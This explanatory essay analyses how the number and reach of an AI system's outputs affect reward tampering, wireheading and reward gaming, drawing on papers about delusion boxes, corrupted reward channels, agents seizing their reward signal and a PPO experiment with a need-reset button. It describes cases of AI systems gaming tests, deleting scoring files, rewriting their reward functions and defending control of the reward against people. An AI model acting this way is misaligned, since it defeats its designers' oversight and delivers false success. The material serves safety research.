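# How the size of an AI system's output space affects reward tampering and wireheading

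## Output spaces, reward signals and tampering

Many AI systems work by choosing outputs that raise a number. This is most explicit in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains a system, called an agent, to act in an environment. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that collects the most reward. The outputs can be steering commands, chess moves, paragraphs of text or code that another program runs. A system's output space is the set of everything it can emit or do, and a policy is a rule that fixes which output it gives in each situation.

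An AI system that is scored by a reward signal can sometimes get a higher reward by interfering with the signal than by doing its task. Whether this becomes more likely as the output space grows depends on the number of outputs and on whether any of them can affect the mechanism that produces the signal, two properties that are easily confused.

### Observed reward and true reward

Designers rarely have a direct measure of what they want. Someone who wants a clean office, for example, may have to reward a cleaning robot for how few messes its camera detects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that such a robot might get a perfect score by disabling its vision or covering the messes with something opaque.

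The count is the observed reward, the number that the system maximises. The true reward is how good the result is by the designer's intended standard. Papers use different terms for both. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) calls the observed reward a proxy reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls the true reward a performance function, which is computed alongside the observed reward and hidden from the agent.

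In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, the agent controls a car on an on-ramp. The designer wants short commutes but rewards the agent for the average speed of the vehicles. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the vehicles on the highway far outnumber those on the ramp. It also lengthened the average commute, because the people in the stopped car never reached their destination. Speed was a reasonable thing to measure. Across the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues built, observed and true reward mostly correlated strongly, but the true reward still dropped in five of the nine.

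### Tampering and gaming

The traffic agent left its speed measurements alone. Reward tampering is a different sort of failure, in which the system raises the observed reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide it in two, and a simplified formula makes the division easy to see. Let s be the state of the world, O(s) the data that the sensors report about it, and R the program that turns these data into a number. Then

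observed reward = R(O(s)).

An agent can alter its reward function, R, which Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering. In one of their hypothetical examples, a device that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. An agent can also leave R alone and alter the function's input, O, so that R computes reward from false data. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering. In their example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

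Both definitions depend on the designer's assumptions. The designer of R assumes, for example, that the agent will not interfere with the source code of R or the human feedback that trains it. The agent tampers when it influences R by making such an assumption fail, so manipulating the person who gives the feedback counts as tampering, as does editing the code. A robot may legitimately change what its sensors show by turning its head. Input tampering begins only when the relation between the world and the data falls outside the range the designer intended. Identifying tampering therefore requires knowing which part of the world the designer meant as the reward process, as well as the states, actions and rewards.

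The term "wireheading" is older than "reward tampering". Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace it to 1954 experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. Writers on AI use it mainly for cases where a system takes direct control of its reward signal, which in the formula means changing R or overwriting its result.

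Reward gaming leaves R and O intact and exploits a flaw in what they measure, so that the agent brings about a state that scores well but that the designer did not want. Parking the car on the ramp is gaming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by selecting the best scorers, contains real cases of both gaming and tampering. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, scored candidate programs by the number of tests they passed. Given a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. This is gaming because the tests ran as written. In other experiments, the score measured how closely a program's output matched ideal results stored in text files. One evolved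 program tampered with the scoring by deleting the files, which made the scoring routine give perfect marks to that program and all its competitors. Mutation and selection produced this tampering without any understanding of what a score is.

The border between gaming and tampering is often unclear, and different papers draw it in different places. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering, yet they also describe input tampering as a specific variety of gaming. The term "reward hacking" usually covers both. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Africa and Ting, who let small language models set the grades that served as their own reward, observe that gaming calls for a better specification of the reward, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent has no control over the reward signal. Tampering also requires the output space to contain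 at least one tampering output, meaning an output or sequence of outputs that alters the reward process, whereas gaming can happen without one.

Interest in the size of the output space goes back to proposals for Oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggested limiting such a system to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", because each additional option gives it more room to pass a secret message. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed this into the low-bandwidth Oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers judged safe. They also described the counterfactual Oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Formal work on wireheading ran in parallel. Leike and colleagues credit Ring and Orseau with showing in 2011 that any reinforcement learning agent is vulnerable to a "delusion box"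 that lets it modify its own observations, and Everitt and colleagues later set out design principles that remove the incentive to wirehead. Most of the experiments are more recent. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) traces the research from the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, through formal definitions and measurements in 2022, to language models that tampered with their reward under constructed conditions in 2024. Denison and colleagues had trained those models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, after which the models rewrote their own reward function less than 1% of the time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats this as weak positive evidence and cautions that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

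### Four ways for an output space to grow

An output space grows when the system gains new actions, such as a new command or tool. Making an existing action more fine-grained has a similar effect. In a traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues rounded the acceleration that the agent chose to the nearest multiple of a step ε before applying it to the car. For example, on a range from −1 to 1, a step of 0.5 allows five accelerations and a step of 0.01 allows 201. With the size of the network held fixed, smaller steps left the observed reward roughly unchanged while the true reward fell. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* raises the same concern about an Oracle that goes from three possible answers to about a thousand because it may state a probability to three significant figures.

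The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with output length. A message of k bits can take 2^k forms, so 10 bits allow 1,024 messages. A message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, can take 2^800 forms, a number with 241 digits. An agent that chooses from a set A of actions at each of T steps has |A|^T possible sequences. The agents that Leike and colleagues studied can only move left, right, up or down on small grids, for at most 100 steps, but that still allows 4^100 full-length sequences, or about 1.6 × 10^60.

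Bits and steps measure the same thing, because a choice among |A| actions is worth log₂|A| bits:

|A|^T = 2^(T · log₂|A|).

A full-length run on the grid is therefore 200 bits. Doubling the actions from four to eight adds one bit per step, for a total of 300, and halving ε adds about one bit per step for a continuous action. Doubling the number of steps instead gives 400 bits. These counts are upper bounds on what the agent can bring about, because many sequences, such as left, right, left, right, end in the same place.

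An output space can also grow in reach, which counting outputs does not measure. An output's reach is the part of the world it can affect, which can include the reward process. Connecting a button to a different wire changes its reach, even though the agent still has the same button. In practice, number and reach often grow together. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), which deals with agents that do research by calling search engines, browsers and databases, notes that such tools expand the action space and also let the agent influence the information that goes into its reward.

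### Size against reach

The size of a system's output space does not by itself determine whether the system can tamper with its reward. A chess program that chooses among legal moves cannot edit the record of who won, even on a board a thousand times larger, as long as the software uses each move only to update the position. A program that can only write to the file holding the score or do nothing has just two possible outputs, but one of them can be a tampering output.

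Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent's "empowerment", the largest possible mutual information between its future actions and its future state, but found that this measure can miss large effects from a small set of actions. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it.

For a perfect maximiser, the risk depends on which outputs are available, not on how many. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's starting model, an Oracle picks one output from the set {o₁, …, oₙ, e}. Outputs o₁ to oₙ are ordinary answers, while e eventually leads to the Oracle's release. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that release earns the maximum possible reward. Any Oracle clever enough to find e will therefore choose it, however large n is. If e is removed, adding more harmless answers does not bring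 the problem back.

Tiny output spaces with this sort of reach are easy to build. In one of the grids of Leike and colleagues, the agent has four moves and earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. One cell holds a bucket. An agent standing there sees every plant as watered, whatever its condition, and so collects the maximum observed reward. Leike and colleagues classified this as reward gaming, but it is input tampering by the definitions above. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on a text version. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 against a true reward of 3.41, a gap they describe as consistent with exploiting the observation channel, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts gave the grid and the available moves without explaining the task, so the result is better evidence of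 what an agent can do with four moves than of what the models were trying to do.

The size of the output space still matters, because designers seldom know which outputs can affect the reward signal. Amodei and colleagues expect the probability of a workable hack to rise greatly with the complexity of an agent and its available strategies, as bugs do with the complexity of a program, but they don't measure this. In a crude model where each of n outputs has an independent probability p of being a tampering output, the chance that there is at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1% with 1,024 outputs and practically 100% with 2^30. The model's main weakness is that it assumes independence. Every legal chess move, for example, may pass through the same few lines of code, and if those lines are sound, none of the moves can tamper with the reward.

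If the code that handles an agent's outputs has bugs, longer output sequences or a wider range of outputs can let the agent affect more of the system. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game by taking particular sequences of actions. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set the score directly, though no single button press would be enough.

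*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a 1997 tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe, played on an unbounded board by programs from a class at the University of Texas at Austin. One student entry, an evolved neural network, encoded its moves in a way that allowed enormous coordinates. It evolved to open with a move extremely far away, and this single move won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The scorekeeping stayed intact, so this was gaming rather than reward tampering. If the scorekeeping program had stored the board in the same way, it could have crashed.

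## When an added action can reach the reward signal

Suppose a designer gives a system one new action and changes nothing else. Let A be the old set of actions and A′ the new one, which contains everything in A. Write r̂(a) for the observed reward of an action and r(a) for its true reward. Then

max r̂(a) over A′ ≥ max r̂(a) over A,

because the system can always do what it did before. The best attainable true reward can't fall either, which is part of why extra actions look like a free improvement. However, a system that maximises observed reward picks the action with the highest r̂, and that action can have any value of r at all.

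A hypothetical cleaning robot has a camera that counts messes and three actions that don't tamper with the camera. Its designer then adds an arm that happens to be able to cover the lens with a cloth.

| Action | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mop | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sweep and mop | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cover the camera | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With three actions, the robot sweeps and mops, and its observed and true rewards are both 0.9. When covering the camera is added as a fourth action, the robot chooses it, which raises its observed reward by 0.1 and lowers its true reward by 0.9. If the fourth action were instead dusting, worth 0.6 on both measures, the robot would ignore it, and adding a thousand similar actions would not change its choice. If the robot chose at random, adding the camera action would lower its average true reward only from 0.7 to 0.525, because it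 would cover the camera just a quarter of the time.

The argument carries over to long sequences of actions, since any policy that uses only A is also a policy for A′. It assumes that the old actions have the same effects as before, that the system can predict, or learn to predict, the new action's reward, and that the new action gives more reward than the best honest one. If sweeping and mopping already reliably gave a reward of 1.0, covering the camera would only match it. Africa and Ting derive conditions of this kind for systems that control their own reward channel.

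### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied an extreme version of this enlargement in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational learner that no real computer could run. Each action combines an ordinary act in the world with a program for the delusion box, a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs the program on whatever the world sends. If the world sends o and the program is d, the agent observes d(o). At first d leaves o unchanged, so an agent that never modifies d has exactly its old actions.

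Ring and Orseau asked which of four types of agent would use the box. A reinforcement-learning agent would, because its reward is part of what it observes and it can program the box to show a constant reward of 1. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box being real, and r̄ the reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that honest work earns 1 if there is no box. The agent therefore switches, at the latest, once

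P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and if it yields 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. A higher expected reward from honest work can delay the switch, but can't prevent it unless that reward is the maximum.

A goal-seeking agent would use the box too. Its goal is a condition on its observations, and the value of reaching it halves with every step of delay. If the agent could meet the goal with three faked observations, or in ten steps without the box, a 1/128 chance that the box works would be enough to give both options equal value. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility by correctly guessing its next observation, would program the box to produce monotonous observations.

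The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself, so it would not keep using the box. It has the same actions as the other three agents, with the same reach, but it is protected because its utility does not rise when it feeds itself a signal. Ring and Orseau give supporting arguments for these results, but mostly not full proofs, and the result about knowledge-seeking concerns an optimal agent that already knows its environment.

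*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a simulated agent that approximates AIXI and searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile modifies the agent so that everything it perceives is maximally rewarding. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches for the reward dispenser until the self-modification tile comes within those six steps, then goes straight to that tile instead. Afterwards it has no reason to do anything useful, since every action yields the same reward.

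One response to the delusion box is to give the agent a *model-based utility function*, which scores the state of the world as the agent's model represents it. An agent that understands the box would then see that faking its observations leaves the world unchanged. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that this requires an accurate model, but adds that agents with bad models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. That seems right, but it leaves open how a designer would identify the part of a learned model that the utility function should score.

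### Corrupt rewards and the no-free-lunch theorem

The delusion box lets an agent rewrite any observation. In most real systems the false readings occur only in certain situations, and the agent has to work out which. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, modelled this by extending the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that moves between states by taking actions. Their corrupt-reward version has six parts: a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions, a finite set of rewards between 0 and 1, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a true reward for each state, and a corruption function C. In state s,

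observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s)).

When the reward signal is working correctly, C returns the true reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The same formula covers bugs, deceived supervisors and deliberate seizure of the signal, so it applies to both gaming and tampering.

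They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy collects, on average, than the best policy for that environment. For a class M of possible environments, the worst-case regret Reg(M, π, s₀, t) is the largest regret that policy π could suffer in any of them by time t, starting from state s₀. The no-free-lunch theorem then runs as follows. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and let M allow every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for any π, s₀ and t,

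Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max Reg(M, π′, s₀, t),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. In other words, the cleverest policy can at most halve the worst-case regret of the most foolish one.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. Say the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes a cake. If the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 0.6 for the cake, then in the mirror image they are 1 and 0.4. The robot observes the same rewards in both environments, so it must behave the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two then add up to the number of steps, so the robot can't increase its total in one environment without reducing it by the same amount in the other.

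The theorem holds regardless of how many actions the robot has, as long as all corruption functions remain possible. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since without some restriction on C the observed reward carries no information about the true one. The result is useful because it shows that a designer has to bring in outside knowledge, for instance that certain states are safe or that few states are corrupt.

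The 2017 paper also shows that two Bayesian agents can do almost as badly as possible even when only a limited number of states can be corrupt, most states are fairly good, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. One agent maximises observed reward, while the other maximises true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about it. Even the second can settle permanently on a corrupt state, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt. In the example that proves this, n states could be corrupt, at most two of them are, and the agent has one action leading to each of the n states. The long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n, or 0.75 with four states and 0.99 with a hundred.

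It is tempting to read this as a law that more actions bring more regret. But the increase comes from how the example sets its lowest true reward, which is 1/n, so it is weak evidence about the number of actions as such. What the example does establish is that a couple of corrupt states among very many can be enough if the agent can get to them and its search favours them. (Everitt and colleagues also found that choosing at random among high-scoring states, a method called quantilisation, can limit the damage when corrupt states are rare.)

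### The argument that advanced agents intervene

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent with several explanations of its reward will not default to the one its designer intended. Cohen described the paper's thought experiment in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The box is assumed to be infallible, so the only problem left is conveying its number to the agent.

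As the agent learns what earns reward, two hypotheses fit its experience equally well. Reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The reward is then 1, so the agent keeps the second hypothesis. The designer can't then teach the agent that the box was what mattered, because any further feedback would have to come through the same camera.

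The argument rests on six assumptions, given here in paraphrase.

1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does. The environment includes the machinery that delivers the reward.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that the designer had in mind.
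4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other is cheap. Holding up a sheet of paper loses a few seconds of reward at most.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough action space.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a suboptimal one in any game that it is possible to win. The suboptimal player here is the human who tries to keep control of the reward.

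The first four assumptions are meant to establish that the agent would gain from intervening. The fifth makes intervention possible, and the sixth makes it succeed. The third may be the easiest to dispute, since designers choose how a system learns and might be able to build in such a bias. However, nobody has a reliable way to do this for a goal like "the number on the box".

The fifth assumption requires the output space to be "rich enough" but sets no numerical threshold. The chess program described earlier does not meet this condition, because someone could inspect its software and show that no sequence of moves alters the score. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, an explainer on the paper, also notes that the assumption fails for systems restricted to simple actions, while internet access would open up many complex ones. A text channel to a human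 has a small alphabet, but its effects can include anything a persuasive enough message might lead the human to do. So "rich" here mostly describes how much the outputs can affect, though the number of possible outputs also matters, because a longer message has more room for persuasive content.

The assumption also puts the burden of proof on the designer, because it treats tampering as probably possible until someone can rule it out. Ordinary engineering tends to treat a system as sound until someone finds a fault. A designer could meet the stricter standard for a small closed program, but it is hard to imagine what the proof would look like for an agent with a web browser. If nobody can prove that an intervention is impossible, that is some reason to expect one to exist, and the reason is stronger for an agent with many far-reaching actions than for one with a few. It doesn't show that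 any particular system can be tampered with.

An article in The Decoder describes the argument's conclusion, that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that its camera sees a 1 forever, and could always use more energy to guard the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people. This conclusion requires an agent that can tamper and that also plans over a very long time. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, and also attribute the danger to what the agent can bring about. They observe that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective, but argue that pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe once an agent is capable enough.

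### The same seven actions, with and without a reset

All of this concerns agents that reason well. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests what an ordinary learning algorithm does when one of its actions starts to reach the reward signal. It uses two puzzles from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees the 7 × 7 area of squares around it and has seven actions, the last of which, "done", does nothing in either puzzle.

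Metoyer added a second reward to the one for finishing. The agent has three needs, each a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and creeps upwards. Seeing something new relieves the first a little, picking up an object relieves the second, and opening a door relieves the third. The total drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, which is 0.75 at the start, and the agent earns whatever reduction in D it achieves at each step:

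reward at step t = D(t) − D(t + 1).

In half the experiment, "done" still did nothing, but in the other half it reset all three needs to zero, and the agent received the relief as reward. This is input tampering because the reset falsifies the need values that the reward function uses.

The reward seemed plausibly safe because it has a ceiling. When the steps of an episode are added up, every intermediate D cancels, leaving D at the start minus D at the end. No policy can earn more than 0.75 from its needs, however often it presses the button, so an agent that never finishes the puzzle earns at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that an agent could always earn more by finishing. Where the reset was available, pressing it once or twice on the way to the goal gave a total of at least 1.462. In exact calculations on a smaller grid, the best policy also presses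 once or twice and still reaches the goal, and the presses add only 0.012 or 0.048, depending on how fast the needs grow.

The algorithm, PPO, learned something quite different. PPO is a standard method that shifts a policy towards actions that turned out better than expected. Metoyer trained it from different random starting points, or seeds. It solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 seeds with the inert button, but in only 2 of the same 80 with the reset. In KeyCorridor the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. Metoyer had predicted 6 successes in KeyCorridor with the reset, so the effect was larger than expected.

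The failed agents mostly did not press the reset button over and over. A policy that picks uniformly among seven actions presses each on 14% of steps. The DoorKey agents pressed the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, and their choices overall were close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes and opened the door in about one in six. When Metoyer replayed the trained policies, they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum relief but less than half the total reward of the best solutions. Metoyer summarizes the result as PPO failing to learn the task, which is more cautious than saying it learned to tamper.

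Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random will press the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which keeps its needs low and secures nearly all of the available relief. This leaves the agent little to learn from its needs. The reward for reaching the goal is rare, and the button's frequent small rewards may mask it during training. The logs are consistent with this explanation. Nearly every DoorKey agent reached the goal by chance early on, half of them within about the first 27,000 of two million training steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before failing.

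The needs were a good training signal until the agent could satisfy them directly. In the DoorKey setting where the comparison is informative, PPO solved 11 of 20 seeds with the task reward alone, 20 of 20 with the needs added, and 1 of 20 with the needs and the reset. With the reset available, adding the needs was therefore worse than leaving them out. In a similar older experiment, recounted by Metoyer, Burda and colleagues gave a curiosity-driven agent a television showing noise and an action to change the channel, which drastically slowed its learning.

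Metoyer subtracted a penalty from the reward for each button press and retrained the agent on the same 20 seeds. The agent solved the task on 1 seed with no penalty, on 3 with a penalty of 0.01, and on all 20 with a penalty of either 0.1 or 1. On the small grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the penalties that worked were above this threshold. The result at 0.1 also surprised Metoyer, who had expected PPO to keep tampering and solve only 3 of 20. This remedy requires the designer to know which action tampers with the reward, and a designer who knows that could usually remove the action instead.

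Both halves of the experiment had seven actions and the same number of possible sequences, roughly 10^541 for a full DoorKey episode. They differed only in what one of those actions could affect. The result also qualifies the simple derivation about enlarging A, in which the loss came from a perfect maximiser choosing the new action over the task. In this experiment, a perfect maximiser would have used the new action and still done the task, and the loss came from a learner that fell well short of perfect. An analysis of incentives alone would therefore have judged this reward safe.

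Removing the reset did not prevent all gaming of the reward. When the needs grew quickly, many DoorKey agents with the inert button repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. At one growth rate, agents in 18 of 20 seeds did this. The behavior did not persist in KeyCorridor.

It is unclear how far the main result generalises, because the evidence covers only two easy puzzles and one algorithm (PPO), almost always in the same configuration. Metoyer points out that the setting that rewards PPO for varied choices was never changed, and the policies that failed were the ones whose choices stayed varied. The agent could also always trigger the reset with a single press.

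### Extra actions can hide a tampering sequence

That last detail matters, because a tampering output may take several steps in the right order. Suppose an agent explores by choosing uniformly at random from |A| actions, and that exactly one sequence of k steps tampers with the reward. The chance of hitting it on a given try is

(1/|A|)^k.

An agent choosing randomly among seven actions has a 1 in 16,807 chance of producing a given five-step tampering sequence. With twenty actions, the chance is 1 in 3.2 million. Each of Metoyer's agents trained for two million steps. Over that many steps, a random agent would find the sequence about 119 times on average with seven actions and 0.6 times with twenty. Adding thirteen actions that do nothing therefore makes the tampering nearly 200 times harder to find by chance.

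Everitt and Krakovna's corrupt-reward paper proves a general bound of the same form. Let D now stand for the average number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two states furthest apart by the best route. An agent that chooses actions at random will reach any given state in at most 4D·|A|^(2D) steps on average. If D is 2, this is about 19,000 steps with seven actions and 1.28 million with twenty. Real searches may be much quicker than these upper limits, but the bound shows how steeply the length of a blind search can rise with the number of actions.

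The protection is easy to lose because it depends on the extra actions being harmless, and the crude model of independent risks described earlier suggests that some may not be. If m different sequences of length k tamper with the reward, the chance becomes m/|A|^k, and actions that create new tampering sequences can raise m as fast as |A|^k. The length of the sequence matters more than the number of actions. A single-step reset is hardly any safer among a hundred actions than among seven, since even with a hundred, an agent acting at random would press it about six times in a DoorKey episode.

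Extra actions also make the honest solution harder to find. The shortest solutions to Metoyer's DoorKey layouts took between 9 and 26 steps, while the reset took one. Doubling the number of actions would make both harder to find, but it would affect the longer solutions far more. Extra harmless actions therefore help only where tampering takes longer to find by chance than the task's solution does. Çağatan and Zhao observed a related problem in language models they trained on text versions of safety gridworlds. The models got stuck on locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered safer ones.

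Some agents also don't search blindly. Aslanides' agent could plan six steps ahead, so it went to the self-modification tile without having tried it first. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's first assumption is, in effect, that an advanced agent will think of tampering without having to discover it by accident. A longer list of useless actions only slightly hinders such an agent.

Critics have most strongly disputed whether an agent that thinks of tampering will then do it. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward primarily shapes an agent during training, by strengthening whatever patterns of thought and behaviour preceded it. An agent that earned its reward by solving mazes may end up caring about solving mazes without caring about the reward itself. One critic of Cohen and colleagues gave the example of a monk who can predict that a narcotic would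 feel better than any meditation, but declines it because he also predicts that it would change what he cares about.

If Turner is right, it matters much more whether an agent discovers tampering during training. An agent that never tries the tampering sequence is never reinforced for it, and by the time it is capable enough to work the sequence out, it may already have other aims. A hundred added actions could then make a lasting difference, even though they would not hinder an ideal planner. Many agents, however, have an actor-critic design. *Reward Function Design* explains that these agents judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value, and that the real reward function applies only after they carry the plan out. Training pulls the estimate towards the real reward in familiar situations, but a plan to tamper is usually unfamiliar. The estimate could therefore be far too low, which would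 protect the designer, but it could also be too high.

Cohen replies that his argument doesn't depend on the agent's deeper motives. If an agent refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes, and then pursues success, it is deliberately optimising reward. This seems correct for agents that fit the description, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them, which Turner doubts. The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to about whether an AI would interfere with its reward. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI with other aims would probably still want control of the reward button, if only to stop anyone from using it to change its values.

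Metoyer's agents were far too simple to have views about their own values, but they fit Turner's picture better than that of the ideal maximiser. They encountered the tampering action thousands of times and training rewarded them for it, but they didn't become good at getting reward or solve the puzzle. They got a reward of about 0.7 when 1.46 was available.

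## How choosing among more outputs magnifies errors in the reward

Designers usually don't know which outputs their reward overrates. Most scores are slightly too high or too low, and these errors roughly cancel if a system picks its outputs at random. When the system instead keeps the highest-scoring output, the errors no longer cancel, because an output is more likely to win if its score is too high. The more outputs the system compares, the larger the winner's error tends to be. Economists call this effect in auctions the winner's curse. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that when bidders each estimate what an item is worth, the highest bid usually overestimates it, so the winner overpays.

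### A worked example

Suppose every honest output has a true value V and an error X, and the system sees only the score U = V + X. V and X both come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent of each other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score is real in such cases. With both means at 0, it becomes

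average V among outputs that score u = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The two variances are equal here, so on average half of a score is true value and half is error. The best of 1,000 honest outputs scores about 4.58, of which 2.29 is true value. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of a score would be true value on average. The best of 1,000 would then have a higher score, about 7.25, but a lower true value, about 1.45.

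Even with the noisier measure, comparing a larger number of honest outputs improves the result. Now suppose one output in 10,000 tampers with the reward and scores 10, although its true value is 0.

| Outputs compared | Chance that at least one tampers | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | True value if none could tamper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
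| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.10 | 2.07 | 2.29 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.00 | 0.0001 | 3.11 |

The winner's average true value is the chance that none of the n outputs tampers, (1 − 0.0001)^n, times the average true value of the highest-scoring honest output. This product peaks at roughly 900 outputs, when the chance of including a tampering output is only about 9%, and then falls even though the winner's average score keeps rising. Among 100,000 outputs, ten tamper on average, and any of them outscores the best-scoring honest output, which scores about 6.2.

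True value starts to recover from its collapse at about 900 billion outputs, when there is an even chance that some honest output scores above 10. This happens only because the example fixes the tampering score at 10. If a tampering output could set its score to any number, it would still outscore the honest ones.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that outputs are independent. Suppose that one system in 10,000 has a bug that lets every output tamper, while the other systems are sound. A single output still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of tampering, but comparing 100,000 of them no longer raises that chance, and the winner's average true value is 3.11. Real systems probably fall between these cases. Because n counts only the outputs that the system compares, enlarging the output space raises n only if the system searches the new part of it.

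### Best-of-n sampling

Researchers can vary n directly with a method called best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people would prefer) scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The usual measure of how far this moves the system from its ordinary behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P over outputs and a base distribution Q,

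KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)).

It is zero when P and Q are the same, and it grows as P favours outputs that are rare under Q. For best-of-n the formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where the logarithm is natural and the unit is the nat. To derive it, let u be the fraction of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. A random answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, while the winner's u has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the winner's average of log(n·u^(n−1)), which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

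By this formula, choosing the best of 10 samples moves the system 1.4 nats from its original output distribution, choosing from 1,000 moves it 5.9, and choosing from 100,000 moves it 10.5, so the divergence grows much more slowly than the number of samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound, because its proofs cover models with a limited set of distinct answers, for which the real divergence can be smaller. A small output space can therefore limit how far selection moves the system. For example, an Oracle with three equally likely answers can move at most log 3, or about 1.1 nats, however many samples it draws.

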